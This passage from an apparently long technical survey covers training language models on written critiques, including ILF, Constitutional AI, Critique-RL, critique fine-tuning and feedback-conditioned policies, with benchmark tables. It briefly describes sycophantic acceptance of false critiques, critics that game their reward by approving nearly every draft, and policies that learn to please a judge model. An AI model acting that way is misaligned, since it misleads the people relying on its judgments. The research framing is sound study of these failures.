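They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics problems. With a critic's help, it then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts brought only a slight improvement in the use of critiques. The benefit also carried over to subjects that were not part of the training:

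| Accuracy with a critic's help | Before training | Single-attempt training | Training with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |

The average gain was about 7 points, but two thirds of it came from language puzzles. The model also did better on seven of ten other tasks that involved several turns but no critic, including mazes and Wordle. Its code editing score fell slightly, from 21.33 to 18.67.

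In one published exchange, the problem was to describe how the solution of a differential equation behaves far from the origin. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times, despite two specific corrections, and the last time it did no reasoning before answering. The trained model changed its formula after each critique and was right on the third attempt.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained the solver to predict the critic's comments without seeing the reference solution, much as Weston's networks learned to predict a teacher's replies. The solver could then criticise its own answers, and it improved more this way than with a critic that had the solution. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, with a teacher that has private information and a reward only for the final answer.

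This training makes a model better at using a critique within a conversation, but it doesn't make the particular correction last beyond it. Klissarov and colleagues leave that as an open problem. A better refiner could help by producing good revisions from more of the available critiques, which a method like ILF could then use as training targets.

### Following a critique that is wrong

A model that follows critiques more readily may also follow bad ones. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. Their procedure gives some reason for concern, because the solver never earned a reward for defending a correct answer against false criticism. The critic gave feedback only after a wrong answer and always had reliable information about the right one.

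Most experiments on the use of critiques do not measure how often the refiner spoils a correct draft when given a false critique. The studies described here offer only indirect evidence, from cases where bad critiques prevented a correction or lowered the average score.

In *Feedback Friction*, o4-mini attributed 28% of Claude 3.7's unsolved questions on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, to faulty critiques. The figure was 31% for the version with extended reasoning. In one legal question, a house burned down after its owner had missed two insurance payments, and the solver had to find the owner's best argument for compensation. The critic instructed the solver to examine whether the insurer's duty depended on those payments, and described such duties as typically conditional. According to o4-mini, this led the solver away from the right answer, that the insurer had to pay regardless.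 The critic had the correct option but no explanation of it, so it had to work out the reasoning itself.

Vague criticism may do harm as well. In the experiment with planted mistakes, the large model fixed 84.8% of the reversed causes and effects without a critique, but 79.6% when the critique was just "wrong". The test had about 100 examples, so the difference could be due to chance. Similarly, in *CriticGEC*, an untrained reviser scored lower with comments from an untrained critic than with no comments.

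Selection can make this problem worse when the selection score measures whether a revision followed the critique, as it does for summaries in ILF. A revision that carries out a mistaken critique then gets a high score, and fine-tuning teaches the policy the critic's mistake. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk in their code experiment by checking the critiques by hand and keeping only revisions that passed the unit tests. A pipeline for summaries or advice has no such tests, so it needs a separate check that the critique is correct.

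## Critiques written by models in place of people

Human critiques are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the annotations and evaluations in their study of summarisation. A language model can write a critique of any draft in seconds, as often as training requires, so most researchers who train on critiques have replaced the human critic with a model. However, the model critic may miss the same mistakes as the model it criticises.

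### A direct comparison from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested model-written critiques by repeating their code experiment with InstructGPT, an early GPT-3.5 model, as both critic and refiner. CodeGen's pass@1 was 26% without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on InstructGPT's revisions, it was 19% when InstructGPT's prompts contained one worked example and 25% when they contained two, so the fine-tuning produced no measurable improvement. Fine-tuning with human critiques had given 36%. Chen and colleagues then collected InstructGPT's critiques and revisions for 50, 100 and 200 tasks. Pass rates rose modestly with more data but never reached the result with human critiques.

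Part of the reason is that many of InstructGPT's critiques were useless. Chen and colleagues read 50 critiques from each source and found that the human ones addressed 1.8 bugs on average, while InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. In 14% of its critiques, InstructGPT found nothing to correct, although every program had failed its tests. For example, it responded "Great job!" to a function that counted capital letters when the task was to count letters whose position in the word matched their position in the alphabet.

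The experiment changed the refiner along with the critic, so the critiques may not explain the whole gap between 25% and 36%. They probably explain much of it, since human critiques still gave 32% to 34% when later GPT models wrote the revisions. The test also had only 100 tasks, so the gap could be as small as 1.7 standard errors.

Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. InstructGPT is now several generations old, but none of the later training studies described below includes a human critic for comparison, so the newer evidence comes from tests of revision. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored only about 30% when revising their answers without guidance, and that Gemini gained just 1.8 points over repeated attempts. With targeted feedback, large models reached near-perfect scores within five turns. The models could evidently make most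 corrections but could not work out which ones the task required.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that people still have an advantage in critiquing answers that don't give users what they wanted. Critiques helped their large model about twice as much with real users' complaints as with planted mistakes, though the measurements for real complaints were weaker. The pattern makes sense because a strong model can find a planted mistake, such as a reversed cause and effect, by rereading its answer, but it may have no way to find out what a particular user wanted.

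### Written principles instead of a critic

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already removed the human critic on a much larger scale. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful outputs. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them to its own answers. The supervised stage of their method follows the same draft, critique, revise and fine-tune procedure as ILF:

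1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the same model to criticise its answer accordingly. It writes that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content. The new version advises against the hacking and explains why.
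4. The revision becomes the next draft, and the process repeats with a newly drawn principle until there are four revisions.
5. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. The training data leave out the drafts and critiques.

The procedure produced about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. ILF's largest experiment used 5,000 critiques. Unlike ILF, this stage does not score revisions to select among them, so poor revisions go into the training data along with good ones.

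Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model that had written the drafts, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for harm. It was also less helpful than both. A second stage, which used reinforcement learning on model-generated preferences, brought much larger improvements.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether the critiques were necessary by asking for revisions without them. Critiques made the revisions of smaller models less harmful, as scored by a preference model, but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found many inaccurate or overstated. They kept the critiques mainly because these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

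This result is not very surprising, because the instruction to revise already told the model to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content. The critique could add only the model's own judgment of how that instruction applied. A human critic who notices a mistake gives the refiner information from outside the model. Here the outside information came from the principles, which the model received with or without a critique.

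### A stronger model as the critic

A critic that knows more than the model being trained can also supply outside information. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Refinement Tuning, in which GPT-4 Turbo criticised drafts by Tulu2, a family of open models. For each draft, GPT-4 Turbo listed weaknesses, gave a score from 1 to 10, suggested improvements and wrote a revision. After filtering, 22,000 examples remained.

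The trained model learns to write the draft, the critique and the revision in sequence, so in use it criticises itself and generates roughly twice as much text. Scheurer and colleagues had little success when they trained GPT-3 to write a critique before its revision, but they had a weaker model and fewer examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, removing the critiques from the training sequences lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate by 5.1 points. Of the critique's parts, the listed weaknesses and suggestions mattered about equally, and the score mattered less.

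In a second stage, the model criticised and revised its own new drafts, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revisions. After both stages, the largest model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 9.6% to 25.8%. However, GPT-4 Turbo supplied critiques during training, wrote the answers that the model's were compared with, and judged which were better. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives better answers from one that has learned to write what GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. The trained models also wrote longer answers.

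The results depended heavily on the stronger critic. In the second stage, when the models learned from their own critiques instead, the 7-billion-parameter version lost about a point on average across the benchmarks. The two smaller models also became significantly worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Researchers can also train the critic itself. The simplest way is to train it to imitate existing critiques. *Align Anything* (2024) does this by minimising $-\log \pi(\text{critique} \mid x, \text{draft})$ over a collection of them. The critic learns to sound like its examples, but the loss doesn't depend on whether a critique leads to a better revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases the critic's reward on the revision for code. Its method, CTRL, has a second model revise the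 program using the critique, then runs the result in a sandbox to determine the reward.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extend the idea to tasks without tests. They define the utility of a critique $c$ as the probability that a revision $y$ based on it beats the draft $d$:

$$U(c) = P(y \succ d), \qquad y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x, d, c),$$

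where $\rho$ is the refiner. To estimate it, they sample five revisions per critique and have another model compare each with the draft twice, swapping the order to cancel any preference for the first or second position. A win counts 1 and a tie counts ½. They then train the critic towards the distribution

$$p^*(c \mid x, d) \propto p(c \mid x, d)\, \exp\big(U(c)/\lambda\big),$$

where $p$ is the critic before training and $\lambda$ limits how far it moves. This has the same form as the target in RLHF, but over critiques instead of answers. Suppose one critique has a utility of 0.9 and another 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the target makes the first $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to the second as it was before.

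Yu and colleagues trained five critics this way and had GPT-4 judge the revisions. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic, average utility rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. A version trained on a model's direct preferences between critiques reached only 72.3%. So a critique that a judge prefers is not necessarily more useful to a refiner.

Refiners that revised without a separate critic scored 72.6%, slightly more than with the untrained Llama 2 critic. Most of a critique's measured utility may therefore come from the second attempt itself, because the reward compares the revision only with the draft, not with what the refiner would have written without the critique. The reward also relies on model judges, which often miss the flaws where outside criticism would help a model most.

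A different problem appears even when a computer can check every answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a critic only for the refiner's results did not make it good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the reward is 1 whenever the final answer is correct, a critic can do well by approving nearly everything, since drafts that were already right stay right. Critics trained this way spoiled fewer correct drafts but repaired few wrong ones. When the reward was instead 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a correct one, critics became too aggressive, repairing more mistakes but also leading the refiner to abandon more correct answers.

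Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic receives rewards only for correctly judging whether the draft is right. In the second, it also receives rewards for correct revisions, with a smaller reward for its verdicts and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

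| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitates example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

About 63% of the drafts were wrong, so a critic that labeled every draft "wrong" would have been right 63% of the time. The first two critics did only slightly better, yet their critiques raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. A critic can evidently help a refiner without reliably telling correct drafts from wrong ones. Such critics are a poor basis for training on summaries or advice, where there is no answer key to detect when a bad critique has spoiled a correct draft.

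### Learning to write critiques or to revise from them

A model's critiques are cheap enough to serve as training data for the policy itself. Two methods do this in opposite ways, and both test the policy on the prompt alone:

| Method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| ILF | Prompt | Revision |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | Prompt, draft | Critique |
| Critique-Guided Distillation | Prompt, draft, critique | Revision |

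Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o write critiques of 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites, mostly in mathematics. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. They then trained three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to write these critiques. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Best fine-tuning on answers | Critique Fine-Tuning |
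|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Access to a stronger model does not explain the gain from training on critiques, because the comparison methods included training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. Length does not explain it either, since training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for training on answers. Training on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%.

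Training on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers gave an average of 55.1%, while training on critiques of the answers that came with the dataset gave 57.1%. This fits badly with the usual argument for critiques, that they address the model's own mistakes. Checking flawed solutions may be useful practice in mathematics even when the model didn't write them.

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, argue that a model should learn to use critiques, not write them. A student model writes a draft, and a stronger teacher writes both the critique and the revision. The student then minimises

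$$-\log \pi(\text{revision} \mid x, \text{draft}, \text{critique}).$$

The student sees a draft and a critique during training but only the prompt in use, so the method depends on the improvement carrying over to the prompt alone. The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which already followed instructions, as the student and Llama 3.3 70B as the main teacher. IFEval measures how well a model obeys instructions that a program can check.

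| Training | Average on five mathematics tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 76.9% |
| Teacher's answers | 43.7% | 77.5% |
| Critique Fine-Tuning, Llama teacher | 41.5% | not reported |
| Critique Fine-Tuning, GPT-4o's critiques | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| Critique-Guided Distillation | 46.9% | 76.1% |

Critique-Guided Distillation scored 5.4 points higher than Critique Fine-Tuning when both used the same teacher. More than half of that lead came from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where it answered six more correctly. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student and a different shared teacher, it averaged 49.0%, against 42.2% for Critique Fine-Tuning. The paper prints 46.9% for Critique Fine-Tuning, which does not match the method's individual scores. But Critique Fine-Tuning with GPT-4o's critiques reached 48.9% on the same tests, so the choice of critic mattered about as much as the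 choice of method.

The drop on IFEval is a more serious objection to Critique Fine-Tuning. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute it to training the model only to write critiques, which makes it drift away from the format of an answer. Wang and colleagues had reported a rise from 26.6% to 33.5%. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues used a base model that had little instruction-following ability to lose.

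Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also ran the shuffled-critique control during training. They kept the drafts and revisions of about 10,000 problems fixed and changed only the critiques in the student's input. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.5% with the right critiques, 54.0% with one generic sentence and 53.3% with critiques of other problems. On AMC23 the figures were 31.7%, 26.7% and 18.3%. The student did use the content of the critiques, and irrelevant ones did harm. But specific critiques beat a generic sentence by only 1.5 points on the larger test. The teacher had written every revision with the right critique in view, so the experiment doesn't measure what the critiques contributed to those training targets.

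### What happens to human oversight

Chen and colleagues describe ILF as a weak version of *scalable oversight*, the effort to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to do or check. They argue that people can improve a model by evaluating its outputs, without writing better ones, because the model can use its own abilities to make the improvements. For example, someone who could not write a good program might still notice that a program adds up the wrong numbers.

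The experiment supports this only in part. Annotators had to explain how to fix each program, which requires knowing most of the solution, and the refiner also needed some repairs or worked examples. MBPP's beginner exercises were also easy for the annotators, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that people cannot do themselves.

When a model writes the critiques, people no longer judge individual outputs, so they have to influence training in another way. They do this through the principles and prompts in Constitutional AI, and through an answer key in Critique-RL, but the tasks that make oversight difficult have no answer key. Critique-Guided Distillation relies on a stronger teacher, so it can pass on good judgement but cannot supervise the strongest model available.

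Bai and colleagues think models may be needed to supervise AI systems once those systems outperform people, provided that the supervising model's abilities keep pace and it still shares its developers' goals. They also warn that this automates decisions further and may obscure them. A short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, but someone still has to check how the model applies the principles, because Bai and colleagues found many of its critiques inaccurate when they read them.

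Human critiques can help check the critiques that models write. Bai and colleagues suggested that models could learn to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate an AI system's behaviour. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly uses human critiques to train models that judge answers. It breaks a model's critique into separate claims and matches them against human ones. This comparison could expose a judge that picks the better answer for the wrong reasons, which a test based on preference labels alone would miss.

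People also know things that no critic model can infer from the draft. An annotator may know that a colleague will misread a sentence, or that a technically correct answer is useless in a particular hospital. Some critiques express only a preference, like the request for a vegan recipe that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out of their data. Even a much better critic model would have found no mistake in the original recipe, because only the user knew it had to be vegan.

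## Training a model to condition on the feedback its outputs received

ILF and Critique-Guided Distillation both train the policy to imitate a revision. If the refiner never produces a good one, the draft and its critique go unused, as happened with 50 of the 128 tasks in Chen and colleagues' code experiment. Hindsight conditioning needs no revision because it trains the policy to produce the original draft from a prompt that includes the feedback on that draft. For example, the program `sum(lst)` fails the summing task, but the policy can still learn from it as an example of a program that receives the comment "sums every element".

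### Learning from missed goals

The idea comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot has to push a block to the left edge of a table and pushes it to the right edge instead. The attempt failed, but it shows how to reach the right edge. Researchers can therefore change the recorded goal to the right edge and train on the attempt as a success, a technique called goal relabelling. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) connects feedback-conditioned language models to goal relabelling, for which it cites Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017).

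Return-conditioned policies use scores as the feedback. Researchers record the total reward of each attempt, train a network to choose the recorded actions given that total, and then give it a high total as input. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) traces this approach from "upside-down" reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer, which treats the problem as predicting a sequence. Two later systems applied it to language models. Quark groups outputs by reward and puts a special token for the group before the prompt, and SteerLM uses numerical scores.

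The main reason to expect words to work better than newly added tokens is that the model has already learned something about a word like "nontoxic", while it must learn what a new token means from scratch. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) describes an early method that uses words, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. It rewrites the original instruction to fit the feedback, then trains the model on the rewritten instruction and the unchanged output. On 12 reasoning tasks, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes better.

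### Good and bad outputs in one text

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel put several outputs for the same prompt into one training text, each with a phrase that rates it. For the summing task, the text might be:

```text
Sum every other element.  Bad: return sum(lst)  Good: return sum(lst[::2])
```

The policy trains on the whole sequence $z$, but the loss counts only the tokens of the outputs:

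$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token in either program and 0 for the task and the words "Bad" and "Good". The policy therefore learns to write programs that fit their ratings, and gets no practice in writing the ratings.

Putting both outputs in one text lets the model compare them, but the two programs are nearly identical, so the model could predict most of the second by copying the first. Liu and colleagues discourage this by hiding randomly chosen earlier tokens during training. At test time, the model receives the user's prompt and the word "Good", with no earlier output.

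For this method, people rated or compared outputs but wrote no critiques. Liu and colleagues used templates to turn these judgments into phrases. The experiments therefore test a new way of using preference labels and provide no evidence about what a model can learn from a person's explanation.

In the human evaluation, 75 labelers compared summaries from two versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, one trained with Chain of Hindsight and the other with RLHF. They preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons and RLHF in 30.8%, and rated 24.0% as ties. Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of comparisons. But RLHF is sensitive to its training settings, so the result may only mean that the RLHF model was badly tuned.

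A comparison by other researchers gave different results. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) reports results for several methods on LLaMA-7B, trained on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The reward score comes from a reward model not used in training, and BLEU measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Training | Reward score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.94 | 13.13 |
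| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.83 | 21.80 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 21.19 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.00 | 24.06 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 22.62 |

Chain of Hindsight had the highest overlap with the reference answers but a lower reward score than plain fine-tuning. On the harmlessness prompts it scored 45.47, below the untrained model's 51.16. This comparison also has weaknesses, since it was meant to promote another method and used a reward model instead of people to score the outputs. Its RLHF model barely beat supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF may have been poorly tuned here as well. Together, the two studies leave it unclear whether Chain of Hindsight is better than the standard methods.

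### From fixed phrases to free comments

Abadal Lloret and colleagues call their method ALT, short for alignment with textual feedback. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes outputs for a set of prompts. From the second round on, the prompts include the feedback the researchers want, such as "nontoxic".
2. A feedback provider describes each output in words.
3. The policy trains on all the outputs collected so far, with the description in front of the prompt.

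The loss in the third step is

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x, f) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f)\big) - \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, f)\big),$$

where $f$ is the feedback, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the policy's outputs vary a lot. The second term keeps the policy near its starting point. It mattered when the task was to reduce toxicity, since gibberish is not toxic either. In the other experiments, Abadal Lloret and colleagues found they could drop it.

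For toxicity, they trained GPT-2 with five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", assigned according to scores from Google's Perspective API. They then drew 25 continuations of each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.082 with ALT and 0.218 with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The claim that ALT cut toxicity by 62% is based on these two figures. However, the PPO figure came from an earlier paper, and Google had changed its scoring since. When the researchers rescored Quark's model, its toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without further training. ALT's score was about 45% lower than Quark's new score, which is the fairer comparison.

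The summarization experiment isolates the effect of words more cleanly. The researchers trained GPT-J with five reward levels, labeled either with Quark's special tokens or with ALT's phrases, which ranged from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those of a PPO model. ALT won 50% of the time and Quark 36%, so replacing meaningless tokens with ordinary words helped considerably. ALT's summaries were also shorter, averaging 46 tokens to PPO's 68.

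ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with PPO's 116,000. But it needed 96 summaries for every prompt, almost 200,000 in each round, and trained on just 10 of the 96, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of its total compute.

Because all of these phrases are still labels, Abadal Lloret and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to comment freely on each summary, but this version failed. After six rounds, the policy's summaries had changed noticeably, but they beat the starting model's only 51% of the time and PPO's 33% of the time. The reward model scored them at 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, but was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list. In a dialogue experiment where it picked one of four phrases, the number of answers it rated "Harmless and very helpful"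 rose by 49%.

### Bayes' rule and the chance of praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, work out what a model trained this way should learn. Suppose a reference model writes the output $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and a critic responds with the comment $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x, y)$. The pair then turns up in the training data with a probability equal to the product of the two. Cross-entropy training on $-\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$ is at its best when the policy matches how often each output occurs among those that received the comment $c$. By Bayes' rule, that is

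$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y')}.$$

Consider a model with only two possible outputs. It usually writes the worse one, which seldom earns praise.

| | Worse output | Better output |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of praise | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Probability when asked for praise | 0.31 | 0.69 |
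| Probability when asked for criticism | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Before training, 26 of every 100 outputs earned praise, and 18 of those 26 were the better output, a proportion of 0.69. After training, the model earns praise 65% of the time when prompted to produce output that earns it.

This distribution also solves a reinforcement learning problem. Luo and colleagues show that it maximises the expected value of $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, where $c^+$ is the praise, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. It is therefore the posterior that Korbak and colleagues found for RLHF, with the log-probability of praise as the reward and a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1. Conditioning produces this distribution without anyone calculating the reward, which would be difficult when the critic is a person.

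The formula also casts doubt on the promise that nothing is wasted, because the 74 outputs that earned criticism play no part in the calculation of 0.31 and 0.69. If the model learned each condition perfectly, it would behave under praise exactly as if it had trained only on the praised outputs. The criticized outputs can still help a real network, because it uses the same weights for every condition and may learn what praise means from the contrast. Experiments are needed to find out whether they help in practice.

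### Training offline, then asking for praise

Luo and colleagues call their model a feedback-conditional policy. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, separately, on questions from many subjects. GPT-5-nano critiqued each answer with a casual comment like a user's, a more careful one like a reviewer's, and a score.

In the offline stage, the base model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, and skipped problems where all eight were correct or all eight were incorrect. They then trained the policy on both answers, placing the comment on each answer before the problem.

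The online stage starts from this policy and repeats three steps. First, the researchers draw a favourable comment from a pool and ask the policy for answers that deserve it. GPT-5-nano then writes a new comment on each answer. Finally, the policy trains on each answer paired with its new comment instead of the favourable one. If the policy was asked for an "accurate and clear" answer but made a mistake, it therefore trains on that answer paired with a complaint about the mistake.

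The table compares this with rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, and with GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores as rewards. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
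| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In the offline comparison, the policy trained on both right and wrong answers did slightly worse than the one trained on right answers alone, although the latter also had a more reliable signal because it used correctness rather than GPT-5-nano's assessments. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online stage, where the method matched GRPO. The 0.3-point leads there are too small to be meaningful.

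GRPO is usually stronger in mathematics when a program checks the final answers, but here it used scores from a small model. The comparison is fair because both methods learned from the same critic, but it doesn't show that learning from comments can work as well as learning from an answer key. The feedback-conditional method also relied on checks and scores, since Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the offline answers and GPT-5-nano's scores to build the pool of praise.

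Their clearest result is that the policy's answers depend on the comment it is given. The offline policy solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when asked for accurate, clear work, compared with 63.8% for the base model. When asked for incoherent, incomplete work, it solved 17.1%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under plain praise. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen solved 76% to 78% whichever comment it was given. So the bad examples taught the policy to do badly on request, without making it worse than the base model when asked to do well.

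Rough comments were enough for much of this. Average accuracy in mathematics was 32.8% with only the casual, user-like comments and 35.3% with only the reviewer-like ones, under the same settings. Changing how often the policy collected new answers made a larger difference, of 3.4 points. Critique Fine-Tuning, which trains the model to write the comments, fell to 9.1% with feedback this coarse. Wang and colleagues had greatly improved the same base model with it by using GPT-4o's detailed critiques, so the quality of the critique matters far more when the model has to learn to write it.

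### Why the online stage matters

The online stage improves on the offline one because each round starts from better outputs. In the example with two outputs, the policy now writes the better one 69% of the time. If its answers receive new comments and it trains on them, the 0.69 takes the place of the original 0.2 in Bayes' rule, and the next result is 0.95. Assuming perfect learning and the same words of praise each time, the policy after $n$ rounds is

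$$\pi_n(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c^+ \mid x, y)^n.$$

This is the same as dividing the KL penalty by $n$, so over repeated rounds a method that keeps the model close to its starting point gradually becomes one that optimizes only for praise.

The policy can't move far from its data in a single round. The better output in the example is nine times as likely to earn praise, so conditioning on praise multiplies its odds by nine. If the model had written that output only once in a thousand attempts, conditioning would raise its probability to just under 1%. Four rounds would raise it to about 87%, provided that the output appeared in the samples. An output that the model never writes stays at zero, however many rounds there are. ILF can avoid this limit because a refiner that reads a good critique can write programs that the policy would almost never have found.

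Repeated rounds of training also amplify any other qualities mentioned in the praise. Many of the favourable comments in Luo and colleagues' pool described an answer as concise. The reward is the chance of receiving one particular comment, so using "correct and concise" as that comment rewards brevity as well as correctness. Short answers received such comments more often, so each round made the answers shorter, and training became unstable. Once the researchers removed comments about length from the pool, the answers grew longer, as they do with GRPO.

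### When asking for praise fails

Vague praise barely changes the policy. Suppose the critic says "nice work" about 60% of the better outputs and 50% of the worse ones. Conditioning on that comment raises the better output's probability from 0.20 to 0.23. If the critic says it about 95% of both, the probability stays at 0.20 because the comment carries no information about the output. If a critic tends to praise confident wording, the policy will learn to sound confident. GPT-3.5's comments on summaries were contradictory and probably depended too little on the summary for ALT to learn much from them.

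Rare praise is also a problem because the formula holds only for comments that occur in the training data, and free-form comments are nearly all different. A policy may see each wording once, paired with a single output, and then be prompted at test time with wording that matches none of them. It has to use its knowledge of language to recognise similar comments.

Luo and colleagues hope that their policy can also combine qualities it encountered in separate comments. They compare it to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean, without having been trained on such an image, because its training captions mentioned bananas and surfing separately. Similarly, a policy trained on the comments "correct but redundant" and "compact but full of typos" might produce a correct and compact answer when asked for one. Their experiments hardly test this, because half of the offline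 answers were correct, which made favourable comments common, and the requests at test time came from the same pool of comments.

The most basic limitation is that ALT's training target is the output that received the feedback, and no correction appears anywhere, although Tayal and colleagues describe the method as learning to get from a critique to a correction. In the summing example, the annotator recommended "slicing lst using increment 2", and hindsight conditioning pairs that advice with `sum(lst)`, the program without the slice. Taken literally, this trains the policy to omit the slice when the prompt mentions it, whereas a refiner given the same advice adds it.

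*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* distinguishes between treating feedback as a goal and treating it as information about the current state. A feedback-conditional policy treats a comment as a goal and tries to produce an output that would receive it, so the useful comments at test time are compliments. A refiner instead uses the comment as information about how far the current attempt has got. A model that has read the feedback can use it this way to teach the same model without it, token by token. Treating feedback as a goal loses little when the feedback is a score or a word like "nontoxic", but a human critique that explains how to fix a mistake loses its most valuable part, because the request for praise at test time contains none of the advice.

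## Turning critiques into preference pairs, negative targets and rewards

Hindsight conditioning keeps the critique's wording but has no use for its advice. Other methods discard the wording and convert the critique into something that standard training already accepts. Here is roughly what each conversion makes of the critique of the summing function:

| Conversion | What training receives | What is left of the critique |
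|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | `sum(lst[::2])` is better than `sum(lst)` | The fix, and where it goes if the programs are nearly identical |
| Negative target | Make `)` less likely straight after `sum(lst` | Where the fault is |
| Span reward | −1 for each token of `sum(lst)`, +1 for the first line | Roughly where the fault is |
| Reward model that writes a critique | One low score for the whole program | Better or worse |

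None of these signals gives the policy the reason the draft is wrong, which is that it adds up every element. Tayal and colleagues rank preference pairs as the most compressed use of language, but the two programs in a pair also carry information beyond the label.

### The draft against its revision

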